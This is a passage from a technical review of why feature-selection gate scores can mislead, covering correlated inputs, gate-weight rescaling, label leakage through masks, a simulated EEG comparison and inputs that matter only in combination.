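At a correlation of 0.99, a chance lead of just over 0.01 is enough to give the unnecessary input a score of 1 and the necessary input, x₁, a score of 0. A network with trainable weights can correct this later by adding x₁, but adding it is worthwhile only if the reduction in squared error, 1 − ρ², exceeds λ.

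### The lasso picks one and the elastic net shares

Linear models had the same difficulty long before neural networks had gates. If two inputs are exact copies, the lasso's penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) is the same however a positive total weight is split between them, so the solution is not unique. Statisticians have long observed that the lasso tends to keep one of several near-copies and drop the rest. Faletto and Bien (2022), in *Cluster Stability Selection*, prove this in a simple case. Their target depends on a hidden variable Z and, less strongly, on an observed input x₃. The analyst sees only x₃ and two measurements of Z, x₁ and x₂, each with a little independent noise. In large samples, as λ falls from a high value, the lasso almost always adds one of the two measurements first, with equal probability for each, and then adds x₃ before the other measurement, because the first measurement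 leaves little for the second to explain.

The elastic net, which Zou and Hastie introduced in 2005, adds a penalty on the squared weights, λ₂(w₁² + w₂²). This makes an equal split the cheapest one. A total weight of 0.8 costs 0.64λ₂ if one copy has all of it and 0.32λ₂ if each has 0.4. Near-copies get nearly equal weights. If both weights are positive, setting the slope of the cost to zero for each and subtracting gives

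λ₂(w₁ − w₂) = average of (x₁ − x₂) × (prediction error).

The right-hand side is small when x₁ and x₂ are nearly the same. With inputs and target scaled to variance 1 and λ₂ = 1, two inputs with a correlation of 0.99 have weights that differ by at most √(2 × 0.01) ≈ 0.14.

Sharing credit among copies of an input is more stable than picking one, but it makes each score depend on the number of copies. If ten copies share a total weight of 1, each has 0.1, and an independent input with a weight of 0.2 ranks above all of them. An analyst who keeps only the top-ranked inputs could drop all ten copies, even though together they carry the strongest signal in the data.

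Repeating the selection has a similar effect. Meinshausen and Bühlmann's stability selection runs the lasso on many random halves of the data and scores each input by how often the lasso selects it. Faletto and Bien simulated 200 examples with 100 inputs. Ten inputs were measurements of a hidden variable with a strong effect, each correlated 0.9 with that variable. Another ten were independent inputs with weaker effects, and the other eighty were noise. Any of the ten measurements would have been a better choice for prediction than any of the other ninety inputs, yet they scored lower than many of the weak inputs because the lasso selected different measurements on different halves of the data. For most model sizes, stability selection also predicted worse than the plain lasso.

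Averaging gate scores over many training runs has the same weakness. Two copies whose gates alternate between 1 and 0 average 0.5 each, and ten copies average 0.1. An average of 0.5 doesn't distinguish a copy from an unrelated input of borderline value that training keeps in half of the runs. Recording which inputs appear together does distinguish them, because two copies almost never appear in the same run, whereas two unrelated inputs that each appear in half of the runs appear together in about a quarter of them.

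Faletto and Bien's remedy is to score each group of correlated inputs by the proportion of lasso fits that select at least one member. A fit that selects any of the ten measurements then counts toward their shared score. The analyst has to supply the groups or estimate them beforehand.

### Inclusion probabilities

Bayesian variable selection gives each input a posterior inclusion probability, which resembles a gate score but has a precise meaning. Each input has an indicator that is 1 if the input belongs in the model and 0 if not, so D inputs give 2^D possible models. The analyst assigns prior probabilities to these models and updates them with the data. An input's posterior inclusion probability is the total posterior probability of the models that contain it.

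For two copies of a useful input, the posterior closely resembles the coin-toss rule. Suppose it gives probability 0.495 to each of the models {x₁} and {x₂}, and 0.005 each to the empty model and the model with both. Each input then has an inclusion probability of 0.5. With D inputs there are 2^D models, too many to sum over when D is large, so researchers often approximate the posterior by independent indicators with one probability each, which is the same form as independent gates.

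The usual way to fit the approximation is to minimise the average of log(approximate probability / exact probability) over draws from it. This average is large when the approximation often produces models with low posterior probability. If each copy is given a probability of 0.5, half of the draws contain both copies or neither, and the average is 1.61 (in natural logarithms), compared with 0.70 if one copy is given a probability of 1 and the other 0. The fitted probabilities are therefore close to 1 for one copy and close to 0 for the other, although the exact probability is 0.5 for each.

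Carbonetto and Stephens reported inaccurate inclusion probabilities for correlated inputs in 2012 and attributed them to the independence of the indicators. Mai, Quiroz and Tran (2026), in *Bayesian variable selection via collapsed importance-weighted variational inference over discrete model spaces*, show that the fitting criterion is also responsible. They keep the independent indicators but change the criterion to one that compares N draws at a time. It gives extra weight to models that the posterior considers probable but the approximation rarely produces, so it heavily penalises ignoring one of the two copies. They prove that, if the optimisation finds the best solution, the largest error in any inclusion probability is at most a constant times √(α + 1/(Nα)), where α is a setting between 0 and 1. The error goes to zero if N grows and α shrinks at a suitable rate.

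Mai and colleagues simulated inputs in which j and k had a correlation of 0.8^|j−k|, so neighbours were strongly correlated and distant inputs hardly at all. With 1,000 inputs, the standard criterion gave many probabilities close to 0 or 1 where a long run of a slower, more exact method gave intermediate values. The new criterion corrected much of this. They also used data on body fat in 251 men, with 13 inputs such as weight and waist measurements. Thirteen inputs allow only 8,192 models, so they could compute the exact probabilities, and the new criterion again came closer to these than the standard one did.

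This remedy helps when the gate probabilities are used only to report importance, but it is less useful when the gates also control which inputs a network receives. Even with the correct probabilities of 0.5, independent gates pass both copies or neither in half of the draws, and the network has to predict from those draws during training.

Factorised approximations sometimes still do well with correlated inputs. Ray and Szabó (2019), in *Variational Bayes for high-dimensional linear regression with sparse priors*, simulated data in which every pair of inputs had a correlation of 0.3 or 0.7, and selected inputs whose inclusion probability was above 0.5. Their method found at least 95% of the relevant inputs on average in all four settings. False selections were a problem in only one setting, with 400 inputs and a correlation of 0.7, where they averaged 18% of selections. An older factorised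 method did worse in a setting with 800 inputs, a correlation of 0.7 and more noise. It found 69% of the relevant inputs, and 31% of its selections were false. Ray and Szabó note that one might expect factorised methods to do badly here, and say the effect of correlation is subtle and needs more research.

These results are compatible with those of Mai and colleagues because the two teams measured different things. Ray and Szabó tested whether the method selected the right inputs and estimated their effects well, which would not distinguish a reported probability of 0.99 from a correct value of 0.7. Their theory also excludes identical inputs because it assumes that no small group of inputs can cancel out. If x₁ and x₂ are identical, weights of 1 and −1 cancel them exactly.

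Ray and Szabó found that the arbitrary order of the columns can also affect which inputs are selected, because their algorithm updates one input at a time. With 200 independent inputs, 20 of them relevant, updating from first to last worked almost perfectly when the relevant inputs came first. When they were elsewhere, between 54% and 87% of the selected inputs were irrelevant on average. Starting with the inputs that had the largest weights in a preliminary regression reduced that share to 5% or less.

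Approximating the posterior as if the effects were independent also makes their estimates look too certain. Castillo, L'Huillier and colleagues (2026), in *A variational Bayes approach to inference for low-dimensional parameters*, trace this to how such a factorised approximation is matched to the posterior. If two effects have a normal posterior with correlation r, the approximation gives each effect 1 − r² times its true variance, or 19% at r = 0.9. The paper's method uses a change of variables before fitting to separate a few inputs of interest from the rest. This works well for correlated inputs, but the analyst must choose the inputs of interest in advance.

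### Reporting "one of these"

When the data don't distinguish between two inputs, a separate score for each is the wrong kind of result. The sum-of-single-effects model (SuSiE), which Wang, Sarkar, Carbonetto and Stephens published in 2020, reports sets of inputs instead. It writes the weights of a linear regression as a sum of L vectors, each with exactly one non-zero entry. For each of these single effects, the model calculates the probability that the effect belongs to each input, and these probabilities add up to 1 across the inputs.

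To form a 95% credible set for one effect, the analyst adds inputs in descending order of probability until their probabilities sum to at least 0.95. For two exact copies, each input has probability 0.5, so the set is {x₁, x₂}. This means that, with high probability, one of the two inputs has an effect, but the data do not show which.

Credible sets become smaller as the inputs become easier to distinguish. Suppose the real effect belongs to x₁, whose association with the target is 8 standard errors from zero. If x₂ has a correlation of ρ with x₁, its expected association is 8ρ standard errors. With a broad prior, the probability that an input has the real effect is roughly proportional to exp(z²/2), where z is its association in standard errors. At ρ = 0.99, this gives x₁ a probability of 0.65 and x₂ a probability of 0.35, so the credible set contains both. At ρ = 0.9, the probability of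 x₁ is above 0.99, and the set contains only x₁.

SuSiE still uses a factorised approximation, but it treats effects rather than inputs as independent. Choosing one input to explain an effect can therefore rule out the others. SuSiE is a linear regression model, so it doesn't directly replace the gates of a neural network.

### Experiments with correlated inputs

Yamada and colleagues acknowledge in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* that when some inputs are copies of others, "it is not clear which to select". They report good results on correlated data, including a linear regression in which 10 of 64 inputs affect the target and inputs i and j have a correlation of 0.3^|i−j|. Across 100 simulations, their gates needed fewer examples than Hard Concrete gates, gates without noise or the lasso to recover exactly the right 10 inputs.

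These correlations are weak, at 0.3 between neighbouring inputs and 0.09 between inputs two places apart. A useful measure is the share of an input's variance that remains after the best linear prediction from all the other inputs, which is zero for copies. The simulations described above compare as follows on this measure.

| Simulation | Correlation between inputs | Variance that the other inputs cannot predict |
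|---|---|---|
| *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates* | 0.3 for neighbours | 83% |
| Ray and Szabó, weaker correlation | 0.3 for every pair | 70% |
| Ray and Szabó, stronger correlation | 0.7 for every pair | 30% |
| Mai and colleagues | 0.8 for neighbours | 22% |
| Faletto and Bien, the ten measurements | 0.81 for every pair | 21% |
| Two near-copies | 0.99 | 2% |

Each input in the regression experiment shares only 17% of its variance with the others, so the inputs are easy to tell apart. The experiment shows that stochastic gates tolerate weak correlation, but it doesn't test them on nearly identical inputs.

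A harder test uses a variant of MADELON, an artificial classification problem from a feature selection competition. It has 5 informative inputs, 15 random linear combinations of those 5, and 480 inputs of pure noise. Yamada and colleagues call the original 5 strongly relevant and the 15 combinations weakly relevant. Their gates selected only relevant inputs over a wide range of λ, and also consistently selected five inputs over a wide range. Accuracy was highest with five inputs, and higher than with the lasso or a random forest.

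This is good evidence that the gates can remove redundant inputs and find a small sufficient set, but weaker evidence about the scores of individual inputs. Ignoring the added noise, five of the combinations generally determine the original five inputs, so several different sets of five carry much the same information. The noise also makes the division between strong and weak relevance less clear. Yamada and colleagues describe adding independent noise to each input. If so, the combinations add some information even when the original five are known, because averaging several noisy measurements reduces the noise.

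The handwritten-digit experiment described earlier tests stability directly. Neighbouring pixels in such images tend to be similar. Even with stochastic gates, the selected pixels varied between runs, though much less than with Hard Concrete gates. A pixel that one run leaves out may therefore be about as useful as one it keeps.

### Gates on attention heads

Gate values can also be arbitrary when the gates are placed inside a large language model. These models contain hundreds of attention heads, small units that move information from one position in the text to another. Several heads can do overlapping work. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1. It keeps the model's weights fixed and trains only the gates to predict the correct text for a given task.

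After such training, a gate near 1 may mean that the head is necessary, or it may have stayed there because changing it had little effect on the loss. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates without a penalty first, then fit them twice more from that starting point, once with a small push towards 1 and once with a small push towards 0. If the gate stays high both times, they classify the head as facilitating, meaning it helps with the task. If it stays low both times, they classify the head as interfering. If the gate follows the push, the data do not determine its value, and they call the head irrelevant. The score for irrelevance is G⁺ × (1 − G⁻), where G⁺ and G⁻ are the gate's values after the pushes towards 1 and 0, respectively.

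Nam and colleagues applied this method to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters and repeated each fit with 10 random seeds. In a test of syntax, between 68% and 73% of the heads counted as facilitating in at least one run, but at most 1.5% did so in all ten. The results for mathematics were more consistent, with 18% to 38% of the heads facilitating in every run. They conclude that the models contain several groups of heads, each sufficient for a task.

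The label "irrelevant" can therefore apply either to a head that does nothing or to one that has a substitute. Suppose a task needs only one of two heads, and either will do. A push towards 1 leaves both gates open, while a push towards 0 closes one and leaves the other open because the task still needs it. That run classifies the head whose gate closed as irrelevant and the other as facilitating, and another run may reverse them. To allow for this, Nam and colleagues fitted the gates 10 or 20 times per task when they compared their scores with another method's, and took each head's highest facilitation score. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) uses the same two sets of gates and describes heads whose gates follow the push as having negligible impact. That is true of heads that do nothing, but removing both a head and its substitute could do serious damage.

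## Why a large gate need not mark an important input

Gate scores can mislead even when the inputs are uncorrelated, because a gate's size can change without changing the model's predictions. The network multiplies each input x by its gate z and then by a first-layer weight v, so x affects the output only through the product vzx. If training halves z and doubles v, the output stays the same.

Suppose a model predicts 3x₁ + x₂ from two uncorrelated inputs with variance 1, so that x₁ accounts for 90% of the variance of the prediction. Gates of 1 and 0.5 with weights of 3 and 2 produce this prediction, and so do gates of 0.1 and 1 with weights of 30 and 1. x₁ therefore has the larger gate in the first case but the smaller one in the second. Only a gate of exactly 0 is unambiguous, because its input then has no effect on the prediction, whatever the weight.

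The problem came up early in work on shrinking image-recognition networks. In *Learning Efficient Convolutional Networks through Network Slimming*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2017) attached a trainable scaling factor to each channel, one of the internal maps the network computes from an image. They warned that in a network without normalisation these factors don't indicate a channel's importance, because larger weights can offset smaller factors and produce the same result.

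### Penalties on gates and weights

Gate size is an even less reliable guide to importance when the penalty applies only to the gates. *Rethinking the Smaller-Norm-Less-Informative Assumption in Channel Pruning of Convolution Layers* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2018) shows that a loss which penalises some layers and leaves others free has no minimum. Dividing the penalised parameters by a constant greater than 1 and multiplying the free ones by the same constant always lowers the loss without changing the prediction. For example, halving every gate and doubling the weights it multiplies halves a penalty of λΣz but leaves every input's contribution unchanged. Gradient descent can be slow to make this change, so the final gates depend partly on the learning rate and on when training stops. *ShuffleGate* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect "gate-weight entanglement", in which the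 penalty shrinks a gate, the weights grow to compensate, and weak but useful inputs end up with scores similar to those of noise.

Weight decay, a penalty on squared weights, fixes the gate if it covers both the gates and the weights. Kolb, Frost and colleagues (2025), in *Differentiable Sparsity via D-Gating*, work this out for gates that can take any value. Let v be the vector of all weights that leave one input, z its gate and w = zv the effective weights. For a given w, the penalty

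(λ/2)(‖v‖² + z²)

is smallest when ‖v‖ = |z|, which gives z² = ‖w‖. An input with effective weights of length 0.25 then has a gate of 0.5, and one with length 4 has a gate of 2. The gate is now well defined, but it contains nothing that the first-layer weights did not already contain. Later layers can still amplify the input or ignore it.

Without a penalty, the starting values determine how the effective weight, which is the gate times the weight, is split between the gate z and the weights v. Kolb and colleagues prove that in the limit of small training steps the difference ‖v‖² − z² never changes. Suppose there is a single weight and the effective weight must be 2. If the difference starts at 3, training ends with a gate of 1 and a weight of 2. If it starts at −3, training ends with a gate of 2 and a weight of 1. With the penalty, the difference shrinks in proportion to exp(−2λt), where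 λ is the penalty strength and t is training time, so after a short run or with a weak penalty, the size of the gate still depends partly on the starting values.

Many programs apply weight decay to the weights v and a separate penalty to the gate z. For fixed effective weights w = zv, the total penalty κ‖v‖² + λz is smallest at z = (2κ‖w‖²/λ)^(1/3), as long as this is below 1. If w has length 0.5, the gate is 0.63 when 2κ = λ and 0.29 when κ is ten times smaller. Within one model, such gates still rank inputs by the size of their effective weights, but a gate of 0.63 can't be interpreted without knowing both penalty settings.

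### Normalisation and noise

Batch normalisation rescales a quantity to mean 0 and variance 1 within each batch of examples. If it acts on each input separately after the gate, it cancels the gate completely, as Liu and colleagues point out, so a gate of 0.1 has the same effect as a gate of 1. If it acts before the gate, all inputs reach their gates on the same scale, so at least the choice of units, such as metres or millimetres, doesn't affect the score.

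Ye and colleagues recommend normalising the next layer as well, so that changes of scale in one layer do not affect others. This still doesn't determine the size of an individual gate. Before training, their algorithm multiplies the scaling factors by a constant α and divides the next layer's weights by α. This leaves the output unchanged but alters how quickly the factors and weights change relative to each other during training.

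Binary gates remove the freedom to trade gate size against weight size, because they can only be 0 or 1. Louizos and colleagues clip their gates to make them behave like binary gates. They also adjust weight decay so that the penalty on an open gate's weights does not depend on how far the gate is open, because ordinary weight decay on the product of gate and weight would favor small gates.

Noise has a similar effect in *Feature selection using Stochastic Gates*, where the standard deviation of the noise stays at 0.5 however small the gate becomes. Suppose the target equals x and the weight always takes its best value. The model then leaves 67% of the target's variance unexplained at μ = 0, 34% at μ = 0.5 and 2% at μ = 1.5. A larger weight can't make up for a small gate, because it amplifies the noise as much as the input. It can with sigmoid gates that have no noise, such as CancelOut's.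 The noise also pushes the gates of useful inputs towards 1, so the gate values can no longer be used to rank those inputs.

Huang and colleagues get the same protection in a different way. Instead of shrinking an input towards 0, their gate g mixes it with the value x̃ of the same input from another example in the batch:

gx + (1 − g)x̃.

When the target equals x, the best weight still leaves a share of (1 − g)² / (g² + (1 − g)²) unexplained, which is 99% at g = 0.1, 50% at g = 0.5 and 1% at g = 0.9. With an ordinary gate, the best weight leaves 0% unexplained at all three values.

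Huang and colleagues also offer a proof that the gates of useful inputs go all the way to 1, but it doesn't hold in general. It assumes that a convex error curve falls everywhere at least as fast as it does on average, but such a curve flattens out towards g = 1. With the weight fixed at 1, the squared error in this example is 2(1 − g)², and a penalty of 0.4g stops the gate at 0.9. In their own results on MovieLens, a dataset of film ratings, the gate for genre settled at 0.757.

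In the same experiment, even the better gate was near 0 for the film's ID number but 0.995 for its title, although both identify the film. Adding the ID back changed the AUC (the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one) from 0.8105 to 0.8099. As with exact copies, a gate near 0 for the ID doesn't mean that the film's identity is unimportant.

### Layer bias in recommender systems

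Recommender systems use fields such as city or device type to predict, for instance, whether a user will click on an advertisement. The model turns each field's value into a vector of numbers called an embedding. *FairFS* (Wang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) uses the term layer bias for the error of judging a field by its gate when later layers change the field's influence again. In the simplest case, the next layer rescales the field, and the non-linear layers after it can distort the ranking further.

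The evidence comes from one model, trained on the Criteo advertising dataset with a gate-based method called Droprank. The size of each gate did not match what the first hidden layer did to the same field. This confirms that the mismatch occurs in a real model, but it doesn't measure how often the mismatch puts fields in the wrong order.

FairFS drops the gates and scores a field by the loss's sensitivity to it, meaning how much the loss would change if an uninformative baseline replaced the field's embedding. Testing every field separately would be slow, so FairFS estimates the change from gradients:

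score = (embedding − baseline) × average gradient of the loss between the two.

The gradient passes through all the layers, so it reflects their combined effect on the field. If an embedding shrinks by half and the weights applied to it double, the gradient doubles. With a baseline of 0, the score would stay the same. FairFS uses the average of the example's own field embeddings as its baseline, so the two changes don't cancel exactly.

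Averaging the gradient matters because the loss is usually curved. For a loss of x² + 3, moving from x = 2 to x = 0 lowers the loss by 4. The gradient at x = 2 is 4, and multiplying it by the distance of 2 gives 8, which is too large. The average gradient along the way is 2, and multiplying that by the distance gives the correct answer of 4.

FairFS uses the score twice. During training, it adds λ times the sum of the scores' sizes to the loss, which pushes the model to rely on fewer fields. To save time, it computes these scores using only the gradient at the embedding itself. After training, it computes the scores again on validation data, using gradients from several evenly spaced points, and ranks the fields by score.

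Wang and colleagues tested FairFS on three advertising datasets with four types of model, and report relative improvements of up to 0.20%, 0.22% and 0.35%. Many individual differences are smaller. These are the results on the Avazu dataset for two of the models, with AutoField as the gate-based competitor:

| Model | AUC, all fields | AUC, AutoField | AUC, FairFS | Fields kept by AutoField | Fields kept by FairFS |
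|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFM | 0.7929 | 0.7929 | 0.7932 | 96% | 83% |
| FM | 0.7828 | 0.7830 | 0.7835 | 96% | 71% |

Wang and colleagues call an AUC difference of 0.001 significant in this field, and the gains are smaller than that. Reaching the same accuracy with fewer fields is the more useful result.

Wang and colleagues also ran a one-week test on a commercial advertising platform, where 5% of traffic used fields chosen by FairFS and another 5% used fields chosen by AutoField. For the model that predicts clicks, FairFS removed 23% of the features, revenue per thousand impressions rose by 1.35% and response time fell by 20%. For the model that predicts purchases and similar actions, it removed 40%, revenue did not change and response time fell by 5.4%. They give no margin of error for the revenue figures.

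These results don't isolate the effect of layer bias, because FairFS also differs from AutoField in its baseline and its averaging. The penalty worked best at very low values of λ, between 0 and 0.01, so most of the benefit probably comes from ranking fields by sensitivity after training.

### Masks that carry the answer

All the gates described so far have the same value for every example. Some methods instead choose inputs separately for each example, to explain individual predictions. A selector network takes the whole input and produces a mask, a list of the inputs to keep. A predictor network receives only those inputs and predicts the target. L2X and INVASE, two well-known methods of this kind, train both networks together.

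Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, show that the selector can then pass the answer to the predictor through the mask. In handwritten digit recognition, for example, the selector can identify the digit and keep only pixel 3 when it sees a 3, only pixel 7 for a 7, and so on. The predictor only has to check which pixel was kept, and the pixel's brightness is irrelevant. They prove that if the inputs determine the target and there are at least as many inputs as classes, the best solution under a penalty on the number of inputs kept uses at most one input per example.

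L2X came close to this in practice. Keeping a single pixel per image, it classified 96.0% of digits correctly, compared with 97.8% for a network that saw the whole image. To measure how much the chosen pixels reveal about the digit, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep each pixel with probability ½. A random mask carries no information about the digit, so the evaluator has to learn from the pixels' values. Given L2X's pixels, EVAL-X was right 11.4% of the time, about as often as a random guess. For INVASE, accuracy fell from 93.1% to 50.3%.

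Some evaluations train a new model on the masked images, but this would not expose the problem because the new model can learn the same code.

Joint training can also hide an input that determines which other inputs matter. In one of the artificial datasets, the target depends on x₁ and x₂ when x₁₁ is negative and on x₃ to x₆ otherwise. The selector can use x₁₁ to choose the right group without selecting x₁₁ itself, because the predictor can infer the sign of x₁₁ from the group it receives. L2X selected x₁₁ in 24% of examples and INVASE in 41%, although x₁₁ matters in every example. Jethani and colleagues give a medical example in which a blood test for heart damage may determine whether heart imaging or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. An explanation could then list the heart imaging or X-ray but omit the blood test.

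Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random masks and then trains only the selector to choose good ones, so the predictor cannot learn to infer the label from which inputs the selector chose. REAL-X selected x₁₁ in every example, and on the digits its accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 86.7% under EVAL-X. However, 10.7% of its selections on the same artificial dataset were irrelevant inputs, compared with 1.3% for INVASE. Two radiologists ranked the four methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays, giving REAL-X an average rank of 1.08 and the next best method 2.29.

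Gates that a network computes from the inputs can carry a code of this kind, even when they are continuous numbers. This isn't possible if a gate is the same for every example, because a constant contains no information about any particular example.

### Gate scores tested on simulated EEG

Deshmukh, Brenner and colleagues compared gate scores directly with retrain-based ablation in *Gate-Based Feature Importance in Simulation-Based Inference for EEG* (October 2026). They simulated electrical recordings from the scalp with the Jansen–Rit model, which describes interacting groups of neurons in the cortex. They trained a network to infer four of the model's settings from a recording: connection strength, input drive, the time scale of the neurons' responses and the strength of inhibition. Because they had simulated the recordings, they knew the correct settings.

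The network received seven summary features from each of five electrodes, all standardised to the same variance. A small additional network took the seven features, averaged over the electrodes, as input and computed one gate per feature for each recording. One version used sigmoid gates, which can all be high or low at once. The other used softmax gates, which must add up to 1, so one can rise only if others fall. Training adjusted the gates for accuracy alone, with no penalty for open gates.

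Deshmukh and colleagues ablated each feature and measured the drop in R², the share of variance in the true settings that the estimates explain. They repeated everything with nine random seeds, each with its own 32,768 training simulations, and tested each model on 250 further simulations. The gate score is the gate times the absolute value of the standardised feature, averaged over recordings, electrodes and seeds.

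| Feature removed or scored | Drop in R² | Sigmoid score (rank) | Softmax score (rank) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total signal power | 0.210 | 0.343 (7) | 0.094 (6) |
| Kurtosis | 0.042 | 0.349 (6) | 0.087 (7) |
| Skewness | 0.041 | 0.451 (4) | 0.123 (5) |
| Hjorth complexity | 0.041 | 0.471 (3) | 0.124 (4) |
| Hjorth mobility | 0.031 | 0.595 (1) | 0.126 (2) |
| Dominant frequency | 0.012 | 0.594 (2) | 0.132 (1) |
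| Spectral slope | 0.002 | 0.443 (5) | 0.124 (3) |

Removing total signal power lowered accuracy five times as much as removing any other feature, yet its gate score ranked last with sigmoid gates and next to last with softmax gates. The rank correlation between gate scores and ablation results, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones, averaged −0.61 for sigmoid gates and −0.56 for softmax gates. It was significantly negative for both, with p = 0.0039, the lowest value the test can give with nine seeds.

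The gated models still predicted well, with an R² of 0.792 for sigmoid gates and 0.761 for softmax gates, compared with 0.791 without gates. The two kinds of gate also ranked the inputs fairly similarly (rank correlation 0.64), so consistent scores are not necessarily meaningful.

The exact correlations are weaker evidence than the result for signal power. Kurtosis, skewness and Hjorth complexity differ by 0.001 in the ablation, while the results for each vary by about 0.01 between seeds, so their order is nearly arbitrary. Leaving out signal power weakens both correlations to −0.41.

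Part of the effect also comes from how the score is defined. Standardised features have the same variance but not the same average absolute value, which is 0.80 for a normal distribution and lower for one with a few extreme values. Even if all the gates were equal, the score would rank features with extreme values lower. When Deshmukh and colleagues used the gates alone, the correlations were weaker but still significantly below zero, at −0.30 for sigmoid gates and −0.21 for softmax gates.

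The study does not establish what the gates tracked instead. One possibility is rescaling, since the network could have given signal power a small gate and large weights. Another is encoding, since the gates depend on all seven features and the gates of the other six could have passed information about signal power to the network.

Deshmukh and colleagues also didn't test whether correlation among the features was responsible. Ablation gives a low score to any feature that the others can replace, and some of these features look replaceable. Dominant frequency and Hjorth mobility both measure how fast the signal oscillates, so removing one may have little effect while the other remains. Their high gate scores could then be reasonable, and removing both together would test this. Signal power is the only one of the seven features that changes when the whole signal is multiplied by a constant,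 so the others are poor substitutes for it. Correlation might therefore justify the highest gate scores, but it doesn't explain why signal power has one of the lowest.

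## Why inputs that matter only in combination are missed

Some inputs affect the target only in combination with others, as the two inputs to XOR do. Gates can miss these inputs even when all the inputs are uncorrelated, because each gate's gradient depends on which other gates are open.

Suppose there are k independent inputs, each −1 or 1 with equal probability, and the target is their product. (With k = 2 this is XOR in a different notation.) Suppose also that the network already multiplies its inputs together correctly, so that only the gates still need training. Each gate is open with probability p, independently of the others. If all k gates are open, the prediction is exactly right. If any gate is closed, the product is 0 and the squared error is 1. The expected loss, including the penalty for open gates, is therefore

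1 − p^k + λkp.

Opening one gate removes the error only in draws where all the others are already open. Raising its probability therefore lowers the loss only if the product of the other gates' probabilities exceeds λ. With k = 5, p = 0.5 and λ = 0.1, that product is 0.5⁴ = 0.0625, which is below λ. Gradient descent lowers all five probabilities, which shrinks the product further, until all the gates close. The final loss is 1, although opening all five gates would give a loss of 0.5. Starting from p = 0.57 would have opened them all.

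All five inputs are strongly relevant, so Yamada and colleagues' proposition applies and the best solution keeps every gate open. However, gradient descent does not find this solution.

The resulting scores of 0 look the same as those of pure noise. If one of the five gates closes early, perhaps after an unlucky run of batches, the product for each of the other four is 0, and only the penalty still acts on them, which can close them too. An input can therefore score low because a partner's gate closed early.

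The clipped normal gates of Yamada and colleagues work better than coin-toss gates. The table shows the largest λ at which each type of gate begins to open from its initial value, again with a network that already computes the product. The last column shows 1/k, the largest λ at which keeping all k inputs is worth the penalty.

| Inputs in the product | Coin-toss gates, p = 0.5 | Clipped normal gates, μ = 0.5 | Keeping all inputs is worthwhile |
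|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| 6 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

The clipped normal gates open whenever doing so reduces the loss with up to four inputs, but with six inputs and λ = 0.1 they close, even though opening them all would reduce the loss from 1 to 0.6.

A smaller λ would solve the problem in this calculation. With real data, λ can't be arbitrarily small, because noise inputs reduce the training error a little by chance. A real network also has to learn the product while the gates are changing.

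### Gradients when the partners are closed

In *A Compositional Kernel Model for Feature Learning*, Ruan, Liu and Jordan (2025) prove a more general result for kernel regression, which predicts from the similarity between examples. Their model multiplies each input by a trainable weight, which acts like a gate without noise or an upper limit. An input has a main effect if the average target changes with the value of that input alone. If no input has a main effect, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight is zero when all the weights are zero, so gradient descent that starts there never changes them.

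The slope for an input can become non-zero once its partners have non-zero weights. Ruan and colleagues show that, with the commonly used Laplace kernel and a weak enough penalty on the function's complexity, training cannot settle at a point that includes the partners but leaves the input out. The proof assumes unlimited data and relevant inputs that are independent of each other. It covers where training can stop, but does not establish whether the partners' weights will grow.

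The choice of model matters even for inputs with main effects. With the more familiar Gaussian kernel, the leading change in the loss near zero depends only on an input's linear correlation with the target. If the target is x² and x is symmetric around 0, that correlation is zero, so the leading change doesn't indicate that x is useful.

Methods that sample inputs at random also have difficulty detecting inputs that matter only in combination. *Model-Agnostic Feature Selection via LOCO-Guided Adaptive Minipatch Sampling* (Liu and Zheng, 2026) trains many small models on random subsets of the inputs and examples, compares the models that include an input with those that leave it out, and then samples the more useful inputs more often. The benefit of an input that acts alone is roughly proportional to its sampling probability, but a pair that acts only jointly benefits only the models that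 include both.

In Liu and Zheng's experiments, every input starts with a sampling probability of 0.12, so a given pair appears together in about 1.4% of the models. They prove that the method can still find one pair that matters only in combination among independent inputs, but the pair needs a stronger signal than an input that acts alone. At the starting probability, one of their conditions requires the signal from a single input to exceed 50 times the estimation error, and the signal from a pair to exceed 122 times that error.

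### Local optima on XOR with irrelevant inputs

Networks without gates also have trouble with such targets. In *A study of local optima for learning feature interactions using neural networks*, Guo and Barbu (2020) drew inputs uniformly between −1 and 1 and set the target to 1 if the product of the first k inputs was positive. They used k = 3, 4 and 5 and added irrelevant inputs, for a total of p inputs. They then trained networks with one hidden layer from many random starting points on the same data, so differences between runs came from the training and not the sample.

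Networks with 64 to 128 hidden units fitted 1,000 training examples well, with an AUC above 0.95, when they received only the k relevant inputs. When irrelevant inputs brought the total to 15, accuracy on new data rose with the number of examples but never reached that of a network given only the relevant inputs. For some network sizes, training loss was also especially high at intermediate sample sizes, around 1,000 examples for k = 4 and 3,000 for k = 5. In 100 runs from different starting points, the networks settled at clearly different losses, and these differences carried over to their accuracy on new data.

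Guo and Barbu also measured the "hit time", the average number of random starts needed to reach a training AUC of 0.95. With 20 hidden units and 3,000 examples, the hit time grew faster than exponentially with the number of inputs. They conclude that learning these problems by random restarts is impractical with hundreds of irrelevant inputs. Larger networks fitted the training data perfectly, but beyond a fairly small size they did no better on new data.

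Part of the difficulty comes from the problem itself, whatever the learning method. A hundred ±1 inputs contain about 75 million sets of five. Forty noise-free examples are almost certainly enough to identify the right set, because any given wrong set matches all forty with probability 2⁻⁴⁰. Finding the right set is much harder, because smaller groups of inputs provide no information about which set it is. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) says the examples "look like random noise" until the learner has found the whole combination. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) notes that a shortcut from linear algebra works when the target has no noise, but that with even a little noise, the computation needed is believed to grow as the number of inputs raised to a power proportional to k, the number of inputs in the combination.

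Guo and Barbu's remedy is to start with a network that is too large and to postpone the removal of inputs:

1. Train a network with many hidden units, 1,024 in their XOR experiment.
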